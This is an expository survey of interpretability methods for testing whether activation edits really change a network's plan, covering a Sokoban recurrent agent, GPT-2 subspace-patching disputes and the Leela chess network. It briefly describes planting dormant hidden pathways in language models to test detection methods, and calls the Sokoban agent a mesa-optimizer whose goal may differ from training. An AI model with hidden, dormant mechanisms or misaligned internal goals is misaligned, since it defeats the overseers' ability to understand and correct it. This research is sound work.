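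## Checking that an edit changed the plan and not something else

When an edit sends a Sokoban agent down the long path, it may have replaced the agent's plan, but it may also have damaged the agent, directly changed its next move, or altered something much broader than the plan. The detour looks the same in each case, so researchers need further checks to tell which happened.

### Damage and disturbance

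The simplest check for damage is to let the edited agent keep playing. An agent with a new plan should still finish the level in about as many moves as the new route needs, whereas a damaged one will wander or get its boxes stuck. Taufeeque and colleagues report that overly strong edits can make their agent act at random.

*Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models* (Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar) uses a cruder version of this check, scoring edits to a chess-playing network by whether its moves stayed legal. Edits based on linear probes succeeded 88% of the time, compared with 41% for edits based on sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many separate features. A legal move can still be a blunder, so this check catches only severe damage.

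Making a control edit the same size as the edit being tested takes some care. Adding a vector changes the activations by the vector's length, whatever its direction. Copying activations from another run along a chosen direction changes them only by as much as the two runs differ along that direction. The runs differ very little along most random directions, so a random patch may have no effect simply because it barely changes the activations.

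*The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) uses a stronger control. It compares a language model with a version trained further by reinforcement learning, which solves more competition maths problems. Copying the original model's activations into the trained one, within a small "think subspace", removed 75% of the difference in accuracy. A random subspace removed −3%, meaning that accuracy rose slightly, but a subspace chosen only because the activations vary most along it removed 22%. Patching from the trained model into the original closed 50% of the gap with the think subspace and 25% with the high-variance subspace. The random control alone would have overstated how distinctive the think subspace is.

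### Pushing the next move directly

A vector added just before a network's output can raise the score for "up" without involving any plan. To rule this out, researchers can edit a later move and check that the earlier moves stay the same. In the corridor, changing the third step of the searcher's route did not change the first two.

Taufeeque and colleagues edited the agent's own direction at the square it was standing on and scored the move it made from there, so those edits can't pass this check. This is less of a problem for their box edits, because the agent often has to walk to the box before it can push it.

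Researchers can also block the direct path. In a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. A vector d added at one layer therefore travels to the end unchanged, and the final total is

h + d + r

where h is the total without the edit and r is the change in what the later layers add. If researchers subtract d just before the output, any remaining effect must come from r, that is, from later layers that responded to the edit. Researchers have run tests of this kind on Qwen-3 language models.

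The DRC would need a slightly different test. One could give the part of the network that picks the move its unedited input for one step, while leaving the edit in the memory. If the agent's later moves still follow the edited route, the edit worked through the memory. The test shouldn't require the next move to change as well, because the first move of a real plan might also reach the output through the direct path that the test blocks.

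### A pin and its placebo

An edit can pass all these checks and still change more than its name suggests. *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence*, an ICML 2026 workshop paper, gives an example from a chess transformer with 270 million parameters that Ruoss and colleagues released in 2024. The network estimates how good each legal move is, without running a search, and recommends the move it rates highest.

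The study examines absolute pins, in which a piece may not move because it shields its king from an enemy bishop, rook or queen. A pin is a fact about the present position rather than a plan, but the method is the same. A linear probe detected pins much better than three baselines: a probe on the raw encoding of the board, a probe on an untrained network and a probe trained on random labels. The researchers then patched the activations along the difference between their averages with and without a pin, and the network's estimate of the position's value changed. By the usual standards, they had found a representation of pins that the network uses.

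Two further controls weakened this reading. The first used a placebo direction, which represents a related but different concept, in this case that a king and an enemy sliding piece are on the same line. Every absolute pin requires this alignment, but it often occurs without a pin. At equal strength, the placebo changed the output more than the pin direction did, even though the two directions are nearly orthogonal.

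The pin direction and the alignment direction are nearly orthogonal, so they can't be the same direction. But a large effect was evidently not specific to pins, so the size of the effect can't show that the network was responding to a pin. Testing random directions couldn't have revealed this, because they don't represent anything in chess.

The other control tested whether the edit changed the recommended move, and it rarely did. The network sorts its value estimates into buckets, and the edit often moved an estimate into a different one. Suppose the network rates three moves at 0.62, 0.55 and 0.40, and an edit lowers each by 0.10. All three may land in new buckets, but the first move is still rated highest. An edit can therefore have a large measured effect without changing which move the network plays. The study also found that the probe worked best at a different layer from the one where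 patching had the largest effect, both in this network and in a version with 9 million parameters.

For a Sokoban edit that writes "push this box up", a suitable placebo would be a direction for "this box will move at some point". If the placebo sent the box up as often as the edit did, the content "up" would not explain the edit's effect. A second comparison is to write "down" on the same square, which should send the box down.

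Even a good placebo tests only the alternatives that researchers think of. A 2026 series of forum posts examined one attention head, a component that moves information between input positions, in Maia-3, a chess network that imitates human players. The researchers first thought the head detected knight forks, in which a knight attacks two pieces at once. In *fork around and find out part 3 interpreting the knight*, they report that their earlier causal evidence had misled them. Tests on specially built chess positions showed that the head mostly suppresses knight moves that threaten nothing.

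### The subspace-patching illusion

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes a subtler failure, in which an edit creates a causal link that the network doesn't normally have.

Suppose one part of an agent's network holds a pair of numbers, (a, b). The first, a, is 1 if the agent is about to turn right and −1 if it is about to turn left, but nothing later in the network uses it. The second, b, is 0 in every ordinary game, but later layers would turn the agent right if b rose above 0. Another part of the network determines the agent's actual turn. In Makelov and colleagues' terms, a is causally disconnected and b is dormant.

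Now take a run A that is heading right, with activations (1, 0), and a run B that is heading left, with (−1, 0). We patch from A into B along the diagonal direction v = (1, 1)/√2:

h′ = h_B + (v·h_A − v·h_B)·v

The difference between v·h_A = 1/√2 and v·h_B = −1/√2 is √2, so the patch adds √2v = (1, 1) to the activations. This changes them from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). The dormant number is now 1, and the agent turns right.

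| What we patch from A into B | Result | Turn caused by b |
|---|---|---|
| a only | (1, 0) | none |
| b only | (−1, 0) | none |
| both numbers | (1, 0) | none |
| the diagonal v | (0, 1) | right |

As a probe, the diagonal also decodes the agent's next turn perfectly, giving 0.71 for every right turn and −0.71 for every left turn. An edit along it changes the turn to match. A researcher who ran only these two tests would wrongly conclude that the network uses the plan stored in a.

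Training a probe only to predict the turn does not favor including b, which never varies. The danger is greater with distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it produces the wanted output. This training rewards any direction that produces that output. The Sokoban researchers trained their probes to predict labels, so this illusion is a smaller worry for them.

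Makelov and colleagues found a real case in GPT-2 Small, on a task where the model has to complete sentences like "Anna and Tom were cooking, and Tom passed the salt to" with the name that occurs only once. They used DAS to look for a direction that encodes which name came first, and measured how much a patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction of more than 100% means the model on average prefers the wrong name.

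In the eighth layer's MLP, a block that processes each position separately, patching along the learned direction reduced the preference by 46.7%, but patching the whole block did not reduce it (−8%). At least three quarters of the dimensions of the block's activations have no effect on its output, so the researchers could split the direction into a part that affects the output and a part that doesn't. Patching along only the part that affects the output reduced the preference by just 13.5%. In the residual stream, by contrast, the reduction was 140.7% for the learned direction, 127.5% for the part of it that affects later components, and 123.6% for the whole state.

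"Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?" recommends patching in the residual stream, where information can't bypass the patch, and checking the results by other means. It also acknowledges another possible explanation for its MLP result, which is that the MLP block might contain two directions that both carry the information but normally cancel out, and the patch might separate them. The paper considers this unlikely, partly because the experiments found directions that worked even after the block's weights were replaced with random ones.

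### The reply and the present state of the dispute

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They think the phenomenon reflects how networks spread information over many neurons. They also point out that the MLP patch made GPT-2 choose the other name in only 4.2% of cases, which they count as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a shift of nearly half in the model's preference matters when it comes from a single component, because several such components together would change the answer.

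The reply's main technical argument is that the test for the illusion also rejects good directions. It uses Makelov and colleagues' own toy network, which turns an input x into the three numbers (x, 0, x) and outputs twice the second plus the third. The third number carries x to the output, so patching it from an input of 5 into an input of 1 changes the output from 1 to 5. But when Wu and colleagues removed the part of the third number's direction that doesn't affect the output, patching gave only 1.8.

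That figure depends on scaling. Wu and colleagues left the remaining vector, (0, 0.4, 0.2), at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues patch along the whole line that the vector spans, which means rescaling it to length 1. The activations then become (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 2 × 1.6 + 1.8 = 5, the full effect. So the test as Makelov and colleagues define it does not reject the good direction. Wu and colleagues are still right that the test is unreliable in this network, but the reason is that it doesn't reject the illusory direction either, because removing the ignored part of that direction leaves the same line.

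Later researchers have mostly treated the illusion as a risk to guard against. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) defends its patches by noting that they act on the residual stream and that its method doesn't choose subspaces based on their effect. *Gluing Local Contexts into Global Meaning* (2026) removes a subspace instead of patching it, and checks that the subspace is active in normal use.

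Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, put part of the dispute on a firmer footing. Suppose we split an activation into two perpendicular parts and patch each one separately. For small changes, the two effects sum to what a patch of the entire activation would do:

effect of the whole ≈ effect of the part + effect of the rest

A learned part of the state can therefore have a larger effect than the whole state only if the rest has an opposing effect. In one language model, a DAS direction just before the output had three times the effect of the whole state, so the rest must have had about −2 times that effect. Most of the excess disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS to match the whole state's effect instead of maximizing the effect, so the excess came largely from the training objective. By this standard, even the effect of Makelov and colleagues' residual-stream direction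 is somewhat inflated, at 140.7% against 123.6% for the whole state.

Researchers don't yet know how often edits work through pathways that a network doesn't normally use. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant et al., 2025) showed that common edits produce activations outside a network's normal range. Some of these activations are harmless because later layers ignore the difference, while others switch on hidden pathways. The paper offered no general method for distinguishing the two.

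Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested possible methods by planting hidden pathways in four language models. A planted unit switches on only above a threshold that none of the test prompts reaches, so the models behave as before. Liu and Chen could see exactly which successful edits had depended on the planted units by turning them off.

An edited activation's distance from natural ones was a poor guide to whether the edit had changed the plan. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", two common distance measures did worse than guessing in every model, because the edits that worked through planted pathways tended to lie closer to natural activations. Liu and Chen got better results from a test on later neurons. They recorded each neuron's range in ordinary runs with the same answer, ran the edited network again with every neuron held within its range, and measured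 how much of the decision disappeared. This test identified most of the false successes when the planted pathway drove single neurons out of range, but was often no better than guessing when only the combination of neurons was abnormal.

In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful edits depended on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% on one grammar task, but only for a DAS direction that Liu and Chen had prevented from using the directions most likely to carry the genuine signal. Hidden pathways can clearly mislead a method that searches for large effects. There is only weak evidence that they often do so in ordinary use, though the best available test would miss some of these pathways.

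### When an edit does nothing

A failed edit is just as easy to misread, because the network may hold other copies of the plan that still determine the action. The language model on the grid is an extreme case, since patching one layer never changed its move but patching all of them did. Wu and colleagues found that, within one layer of GPT-2, patching a learned direction in any single attention head never produced the other name, but patching one in the heads' combined output did so about 48% of the time.

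**Later layers may compensate for an edit.** Makelov and colleagues point to backup components in language models, which do little until an edit disables the component they replace. Later layers may also override earlier results. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that early layers in the chess network Leela sometimes find a correct solution that later layers discard. To detect compensation, researchers can hold the later components at their original values and see whether the edit then has an effect.

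The edit may also be in the wrong place. Researchers often edit where the probe is most accurate, but edits worked best elsewhere in the pin study and in several of the Sokoban agents.

In Sokoban, the unedited squares may also conflict with the edit and lead the network to restore the old route. Applying the probe again after the network's next round of computation can show whether this happened. Editing the whole route avoids the conflict, but the larger edit is more likely to cause damage and requires larger control edits.

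A null result needs a positive control showing that the same editing method can change behaviour when it should. Taufeeque and colleagues' box edits partly serve as one for their weaker edits. They show that the method works in that agent, but not that it works for every kind of label. A better control would be a small network trained to follow a route it receives as input, because that network must use the route. If an editing method can't redirect it, the method is too weak for its null results to count as evidence against a plan in other networks.

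Researchers also need to try every plausible site, singly and together, in levels where the new plan is as good as the old one. Otherwise a competent agent may reject the edit for good reasons. And they need enough cases. If an edit fails n times out of n, the highest success rate still compatible with this at the 95% level is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is roughly 3/n. After 30 failures, the edit might still work almost 10% of the time, and after 300, about 1%. The cases must also be independent, so 300 rotated copies of a few levels don't count as 300.

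### An order for the checks

It saves work to begin with the checks whose failure would make the others pointless:

1. Read the plan again after the edit, with a probe trained separately from the one that supplied the edit. If the plan hasn't changed, neither success nor failure says anything about it.
2. Let the agent play on, and compare its competence with that of the unedited agent on the same route.
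3. Run many random edits that change the activations by the same amount, then placebo edits for related concepts and edits that write the opposite content.
4. Change a later move, see whether the earlier ones stay the same, and block the direct path to the output.
5. Compare the effect with that of patching the whole state, and hold later neurons within their normal ranges.
6. If the edit fails, run the positive control and edit the other sites before concluding that the network doesn't use the plan.

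## Testing whether the plan is computed step by step

Suppose the program in the corridor looks up its route instead of searching for one. It has a table that pairs corridor layouts with finished routes, and it follows the route listed for its own layout. A probe can read the route and an edit can change it, just as with a program that searches, but this program computes only which row of the table to read.

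The DRC plays too many different levels for such a table to cover, but it might have learned a function that turns any board into a complete route at once. Probes and route edits can't distinguish this from building a plan piece by piece. To distinguish them, researchers have to find a partial route in the network and observe later computation extending or correcting it.

### Plans that improve with time

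Guez and colleagues based their original case for planning in the DRC partly on the finding that it performed better when given thinking steps. During these steps, the network receives the same observation repeatedly and its chosen moves do nothing.

Bush and colleagues held their agent still for the first five steps of each of 1,000 episodes, which gave it 15 extra runs through its layers (ticks). After each tick, they decoded the plan from the top layer with their one-square probes and compared it with what the agent later did. The probes' macro F1 rose with the number of ticks for both the agent's path and the boxes' routes.

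In this experiment, the board stays the same from the first tick to the fifteenth, so a state-only baseline, which sees only the board, would make the same predictions throughout. Any improvement in prediction over those ticks must come from the network's activations.

Taufeeque and colleagues found that the decoded routes also grew longer during thinking steps, and they report that six thinking steps raise the success rate by 4.7%. A later paper on the same network attributes this increase to ten steps, and both papers credit the figure to Guez and colleagues. Beyond 16 steps, performance drops slightly. The thinking steps mainly prevent early mistakes. In levels that the agent solved with six thinking steps but failed without them, it pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early in the failed attempts.

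A rising probe score does not necessarily mean that the plan is improving. Bush and colleagues trained their probes on activations from the last tick of each step in ordinary games, and Taufeeque and colleagues left out the first five steps of every episode. But the DRC starts each level with a blank memory. If it computed a complete route at once, and its activations then took a dozen ticks to settle into the range the probes were trained on, the score would rise even though the plan had not changed. Researchers could check this by training a separate probe for each tick. If the first tick's probe did as well as the last tick's, the plan was already present at the first tick.

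The score measures how closely the decoded plan matches the agent's later behaviour, not how good the plan is. A network that changed its route at random and then followed the last one it held would also score better at later ticks. The higher success rate is evidence against random changes, but weaker evidence against settling, because a network with a blank memory might play badly until it has settled.

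Taufeeque and colleagues grouped levels by the number of thinking steps after which the agent first solved them, and found that the levels that took more steps had longer optimal solutions. This result is more telling because it begins to suggest that the agent is working out the solution during the settling process.

### Walking in circles

The DRC also sometimes gains extra time on its own by "pacing", or walking in a cycle back to where it started without touching a box. It does this even though each step carries a small penalty. Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 cycles on medium-difficulty levels, most of which began in the first five steps.

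On hard levels, they compared each step in a cycle with a step outside any cycle, taken at the same timestep in another episode. The last row of the table is calculated from the other rows and is not in their paper.

| Decoded box plan | In cycles | Outside cycles |
|---|---|---|
| F1 at the starting point | 51.1 | 68.1 |
| F1 points gained per step | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| Squares added to the plan per step | 2.03 | 1.37 |
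| Share of the remaining gap to 100 closed per step | 2.0% | 1.9% |

Matching memories by time step weakens the settling explanation. Two memories of the same age should have settled about equally, but the decoded plan is much worse where a cycle begins, which suggests that the agent paces when its plan is poor.

Taufeeque and colleagues also say that the plan changes 60% faster during cycles (a ratio of 0.96 to 0.60). But a worse plan has more room to improve, and as a share of that room the two rates are nearly the same. The cycles seem to add more steps of ordinary improvement rather than a faster kind of improvement.

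Three further experiments suggest that the agent paces for the sake of the time:

- Six forced thinking steps at the start of a level removed about 75% of the early cycles.
- When the researchers replaced a cycle of N steps with N thinking steps, the agent then followed the same path for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. Half of the training levels have solutions no longer than that.
- They retrained the agent with an extra action that does nothing and costs less than a move. The cheaper this action was, the more often the agent used it in place of walking, while the total number of steps spent in cycles stayed roughly constant.

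The last result is the most convincing because it shows what training rewards. If the cycles were just clumsy walking, we would not expect the agent to replace them with standing still once it could do so at a low penalty. Some cycles still remained, and Taufeeque and colleagues accept that a small fraction may be accidental.

### What training checkpoints can show

Bush and colleagues also tested whether the plan and the benefit from extra time appear together during training. They had saved and probed 50 copies of the agent over the first 50 million training steps. For each copy, they measured how many more of 1,000 medium-difficulty levels it solved when it had five thinking steps. This number correlated strongly with the probes' scores.

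We would expect this result if the agent used its spare time to improve the decoded plan, but it could also arise because almost everything about a network improves early in training, and any two quantities that rise over the same period will correlate. The 50 copies also come from a single training run, so they are much closer to one observation than to 50.

It would be better to check whether the two measures jump at the same checkpoints, or whether agents from separate training runs that are late to improve on one are also late to improve on the other. Even that would not show whether the benefit comes from the plan. A direct test would be to let an agent think for five steps, restore its plan to what it was after the first tick, and see whether the benefit disappears.

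The benefit from thinking steps also changes with training. In Taufeeque and colleagues' agent, most of the benefit appeared within the first 70 million training steps. It grew a little until 200 million, then held steady on hard levels but slowly declined on medium ones. *Planning Behavior in a Recurrent Neural Network That Plays Sokoban* describes the same early rise, followed by a slow decline on easier levels. Taufeeque and colleagues speculate that the network gets better at judging when to think. If so, an agent that plans well within its normal time will gain little from extra steps, and a small benefit from them is not evidence that the agent doesn't plan.

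### How the network draws a route

The strongest evidence comes from the network's weights. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2026) partly reverse-engineers the agent from the 2024 study. Each of the network's three layers has 32 channels, and each channel is a map with one number for every square of the board. The researchers inspected all 96 channels by hand and call 59 of them path channels, because these hold the routes of the boxes and the agent.

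Each basic path channel stands for one direction. If the box-right channel is strongly active at a square, a box on that square will go right. Short-term channels cover roughly the next ten moves, while long-term channels cover moves up to 50 steps away. This lets the network store two directions for one square, such as "first right, later down". The later move is stored in a long-term channel and passes into a short-term one after the first push, so the order of moves is at least partly explicit.

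Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues tested whether the network relies on the information built up in these channels by replacing it with what the network would compute from a blank memory and the previous observation. The success rate fell by 57.6%. It fell by 10.5% when they replaced the contents of the other 37 channels instead, and by 41.3% when they replaced those of 37 randomly chosen path channels. This test is close to the resetting experiment suggested above, and it indicates that the agent depends on plan information carried over from earlier computation.

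The network extends routes through its convolutional kernels, small grids of weights that compute a channel's new value at a square from values at that square and its neighbours. A simplified corridor shows how. A box stands on square 2 and its target is square 6. Let r(x) be the strength of "push right from square x". The box starts a route at its own square, so r(2) = 1. A push from square 5 would land on the target, so the target starts another route there, with r(5) = 1. All other values are zero. Each update then applies

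r_new(x) = r(x) + a·r(x − 1) + b·r(x + 1)

The weight a extends a route forwards by one push, and b extends it backwards by one. With both set to 0.5, one update gives r(3) = 0.5 from the box's side and r(4) = 0.5 from the target's side, which joins the two pieces into a route from square 2 to square 5. The update also extends the route to squares 1 and 6, and the real network has stopping signals to prevent this. It also has weaker kernels that carry a route from one direction's channel into another's, so the route can turn a corner.

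Walls produce negative values, which the same kernels pass along. Suppose square 4 turns out to be a wall and its value becomes −2. The next update gives r(3) = 0.5 + 0.5·1 + 0.5·(−2) = 0, so the route shrinks by one square. In the real network, this can continue until the route retreats to an earlier junction, where a different direction takes over. If several directions remain active at one square, the short-term channels suppress each other until only the strongest is left. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues call this "winner-takes-all".

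The kernels thus encode part of a transition model, a rule for how a move changes the board. Pushing a box right moves it one square, and the forward kernel shifts activation by the same distance.

### Edits to the machinery

Researchers can test an account of how a plan is computed step by step by altering one part of the mechanism and checking whether the predicted effect occurs. In a level where a box had two equally good routes, down then right or right then down, both routes were visible in the channels at first, but one soon suppressed the other. When Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues set the kernels between the box-down and box-right channels to zero, both routes stayed active.

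The researchers tested the retreat from walls on a large level where the network first drew a route into a dead end. When they made the negative values at the wall positive, the route continued straight through the wall instead of retreating. They then collected cases from 512 levels where part of a route next to a square with a negative value lost more than half its strength in one step. Making that value positive prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases in long-term channels and 48.9% in short-term ones. They attributed the lower figure to the other functions of negative values in short-term channels, such as winner-takes-all.

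The account also explained a known failure. Taufeeque and colleagues found in 2024 that the agent, adapted to larger boards, solved zigzag levels up to 15 by 15 squares but no larger, regardless of thinking time. The later work showed that a route's activation fades as the route gets longer. Multiplying the weights that maintain and extend the routes by a modest factor (1.2 in the paper's appendix, 1.4 in its main text) let the network solve zigzag levels up to 25 by 25. This is a demanding test of the explanation, because an edit that merely disturbed the network would be unlikely to make it solve levels it had always failed.

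Directly editing the box channels redirected boxes only slightly more often than the earlier probe edits did (86.3% against 82.5% on the best-case measure).

The weights also give a view of training that doesn't depend on how predictable the agent's games are. Let s be the average weight from a direction's channel to itself and c the average weight to the channels of other directions. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues tracked

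(s − c) / (|s| + |c|)

which jumps from −1 to +1 by about 19 million steps of training, less than 1% of the total. They read this as the rapid emergence of winner-takes-all. But the formula gives exactly +1 whenever s is positive and c negative, however small both are. The jump therefore dates the moment when the signs became right, and the weights went on growing long afterwards.

Four more agents trained from different random starting points also developed path channels and extension kernels, and most of the networks showed the winner-takes-all pattern. All of them were DRCs playing Sokoban, so a different architecture might have learned something else. In the original network, 21 channels still have no label. The researchers also cannot explain how the agent decides when to switch between boxes, or why moving the agent one square sometimes changes its choice of plan for no good reason.

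### Search or refinement

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded with low confidence that the DRC does not search. They had looked for a probe that could read the value of each plan but found none. The agent's need for thinking steps also didn't track the number of positions that A\*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine. The decoded plan sometimes changed, but they saw no sign of several plans at once.

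The work on path channels overturns that last point, because two competing routes can be active together, and it shows how the network drops one of them. Whether the network evaluates its candidate routes is still disputed. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues compare the activations to a value function, which scores how good an action is, because strong routes survive and blocked ones fade. The 2025 version of the paper, titled *Interpreting learned search*, refers to a "transition model and value function". The 2026 abstract describes a "planning-like algorithm" and part of a transition model. In the slides for their conference talk, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, the researchers use the weaker phrase "sort of a value function".

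One of their experiments shows why they might hedge. They started the network with two partial routes in its memory, one 13 squares long and one 7, each missing its last two squares. The network chose the longer route. When the longer route was missing three squares and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter. So the network normally finds short routes because they connect first, not because it favors short routes as such.

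This is evidence against a comparison of route lengths, but not necessarily against search. The searcher in the corridor uses breadth-first search, a textbook method that finds the shortest route without comparing lengths, because it explores one step further at a time. It is doubtful whether this method would qualify as search under Taufeeque and colleagues' definition, which requires choosing the plan with the highest value.

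Whatever the definition, it is still unclear what the network takes into account. The extension kernels handle each box separately, and the network chooses between alternatives one square at a time. This is consistent with iterative refinement, in which the network repeatedly repairs a collection of route fragments without ever evaluating a whole plan. But Sokoban is hard mainly because one box can get in another's way, and the agent often handles this. The mechanism that accounts for interactions between boxes may be in the parts of the network that nobody has explained.

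It could help to compare two boards on which a box has the same two routes, both connecting at the same moment. On the first board, one route will later block a second box. On the other, the second box is out of the way. If the network avoids that route only on the first board, it evaluates consequences beyond the route itself. Researchers would then have to find where it does so.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues describe the DRC as the first clear example of a mesa-optimizer agent, meaning a trained network that itself optimizes for a goal, which may differ from the one in training. Their evidence that it builds and selects routes is good. Whether picking the first route to connect counts as optimizing for a goal depends on the same unsettled question about evaluation.

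### Foraging agents

The evidence looks very different when researchers decode the future from activations without changing them. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) trained recurrent agents to survive in a 96 by 96 grid world, where they eat cows, drink from lakes and avoid predators. The agents see only a window of 9 by 11 squares. They first explore in widening loops and later return to food patches by direct routes.

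Simmons-Edler and colleagues used linear decoders to predict, from an agent's recurrent state, where it had been and where it would be relative to its starting point. The decoders beat a baseline based on the agent's average displacement for up to 50 to 100 steps in either direction, and they improved over training. The researchers take this as evidence of memory and planning.

The baseline is too weak to support the second half of that claim. An agent starts in the middle of the arena, so one that has walked 40 squares east has at most about eight squares left in that direction and will probably drift back west. A decoder that recovers only the agent's current position can therefore predict some of its later movement, and will beat a baseline that ignores position. A fairer baseline would use the agent's true position, its recent movement and the places where it has found food.

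Another reason for caution is that, in the main experiments, training explicitly rewarded the network for reporting its own position. When the researchers trained agents without this objective, the decoders no longer beat the baseline, but the agents' movement patterns hardly changed. Performance fell in large arenas but not in small ones. The objective evidently helps agents navigate long distances, but they can move in much the same way even when a linear decoder cannot read their future position from the network.

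That comparison intervenes on training, which changes the whole network. Simmons-Edler and colleagues did not edit the decoded future position in a trained agent to test whether it would walk somewhere else, so their results can't show that the agent uses that position. The results also don't show a route being formed while the agent stands still. The foragers may plan, but a memory of where they are and where the food was would be enough to explain the decoding results.

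## The disputed case of a chess network

Researchers have intervened on the chess network Leela in many ways, but they still disagree about whether it works out future moves or recognises familiar patterns.

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that normally uses a neural network to guide an explicit search through possible moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) switched the search off and studied only the policy network, the part that proposes moves. This network takes in one position and gives every legal move a probability in a single pass through 15 layers, with no memory of earlier passes and no extra steps for thinking. A bot that runs a slightly smaller version has reached ratings above 2600 on the chess site Lichess, far better than most amateurs.

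The network is a transformer that processes the 64 squares as a language model processes words, so each square has its own activations. It scores a move using only the final activations at the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on, the target square. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network might also store future moves in the activations of the squares those moves involve.

The paper uses "look-ahead" to mean that the network represents particular moves it is likely to make later and uses them to choose its current move. That amounts to a causally used plan but not to search, which the paper doesn't claim to show.

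### Puzzles that a weaker network gets wrong

In one of Jenner and colleagues' puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, checking the king on h8. Black's only reply is to take the knight with a pawn, which opens the h-file, and White then mates by moving a rook to h4. Jenner and colleagues count every move by either side, so the rook move is the third.

They started from 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning first move. Their first results were noisy. In a blog post with the same title as the paper (Jenner, 2024), Jenner suspects that simple pattern matching was enough for many of these puzzles. The researchers therefore brought in Little Demon 2, a much weaker chess network with 390,000 parameters (Leela has 109 million), and kept a puzzle only if it met three conditions:

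- Little Demon 2 gives each of the player's moves a probability of at most 10%.
- Leela gives each of them at least 50%.
- Little Demon 2 gives the opponent's reply at least 50%, so that there is one clear line of play to look for.

Only 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5%, passed the filter. The results therefore describe rare positions, and Jenner reports that the mechanisms are much less prevalent in random ones. The filter also left a higher proportion of sacrifices. In 83% of the remaining puzzles, compared with 47% of the original collection, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture the piece that has just moved there.

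### How to corrupt a position

Activation patching needs a second position to copy activations from. If researchers pick another puzzle at random, the two positions differ in nearly every way, and many parts of the network seem important. If they instead add an enemy pawn that attacks g6, the knight move becomes bad for an obvious reason, and patching mostly reveals how the network detects attacked squares.

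Jenner and colleagues wanted small changes that spoil the best move for a reason that is hard to see. For each puzzle, they generated a few hundred candidates by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving another piece to an empty square. They kept a candidate if it cut Leela's probability for the best move to below 10% while barely lowering Little Demon 2's. They also dropped changes that made the position much better for the player, since these often created a different winning move, such as taking a queen. Of the rest, they chose the change that altered Little Demon 2's move probabilities least.

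The original and corrupted positions are close to a matched pair, but the researchers didn't have to name the shortcuts they held constant, because they held constant whatever Little Demon 2 responds to. This method works automatically on thousands of positions. But Little Demon 2 is about 280 times smaller than Leela, so it can only control for simple shortcuts. Both filters would miss an elaborate pattern that Leela has memorised and Little Demon 2 hasn't.

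### The squares of future moves

The researchers copied activations from the corrupted position into the original one, one square and one layer at a time, and measured how far the log odds of the best move fell. The log odds of a move with probability p are log(p / (1 − p)).

In layer 10, patching the target square of the third move (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to cut a probability of 50% to 13%. As a stricter control than a random square, the researchers took the largest effect from any other square in each puzzle, excluding the corrupted square and the first move's target, which were bound to matter. These largest effects averaged 0.55, enough to cut 50% to 37%.

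The effect was also largest at the corrupted square in early layers, at the third move's target in middle layers and at the first move's target in late layers, so something has to carry information from h4 to g6. Jenner and colleagues found that an attention head, the twelfth in layer 12 (L12H12), often does this. An attention head gives every pair of squares a weight that sets how much one square reads from the other. In 29.8% of puzzles, the largest of L12H12's 4,096 weights was for the first move's target reading from the third move's target.

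Setting this one weight to zero lowered the log odds of the best move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. A drop of 1.5 would reduce a move's probability from 50% to 18%. Setting the other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect. Jenner and colleagues describe the head as moving information "backward in time", from a later move to an earlier one.

Other heads seem to compute what the later move would achieve. The researchers identified 78 heads whose attention follows the moves of a knight, bishop or rook. When one of these pieces made the third move, they blocked the heads for that piece from attending to the square where it would land. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles with more than three moves. Blocking the heads for the wrong pieces, or blocking a random square, had little effect.

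These averages depend heavily on sacrifices. In the 17% of puzzles where the first two moves land on different squares, the effects were generally much weaker. For L12H12 the result reversed, and removing the other 4,095 weights did more harm than removing the one from the third move to the first. Jenner and colleagues suggest that some of the components they found may be specialised for sacrifices.

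### The 92% probe

The probe has the form of an attention head and, like Sion's, uses two learned matrices to find the best match. It predicts the third move's target square from the activations at the first move's target square. After layer 12 it was right 92% of the time. The same kind of probe on a randomly initialised copy of Leela was right 15% of the time.

Jenner and colleagues don't report the baseline that is also missing for the Sokoban probes, a small network trained on the board. The filter gives some idea of how well such a network would do. Little Demon 2 gave the third move a probability of at most 10% even when it saw the later position in which the move is played, so the move is not obvious from the board, at least to Little Demon 2. But Little Demon 2 learned to play chess in general, and a predictor of the same size trained on the 70% of puzzles that the probe trained on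 could learn how such puzzles usually go, for example that a mate often follows a sacrifice.

Jenner is also cautious about the probe. In an interview with Filan (2024), *38.3 - Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, he says that the probe alone would be suggestive but hard to interpret, and that the interventions are more robust but less obviously about look-ahead. He adds that subtracting the probe's direction from the activations often made Leela play worse, but so did random changes of similar size. The researchers have no result in which adding a direction from the probe made Leela choose a different move.

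The evidence for Leela is weaker in one respect than the evidence for the DRC. Bush and colleagues wrote a new route into the DRC, and it followed that route. Jenner and colleagues only damaged what seems to be a representation of the rook move, after which Leela stopped preferring the knight move.

### The objection from patterns

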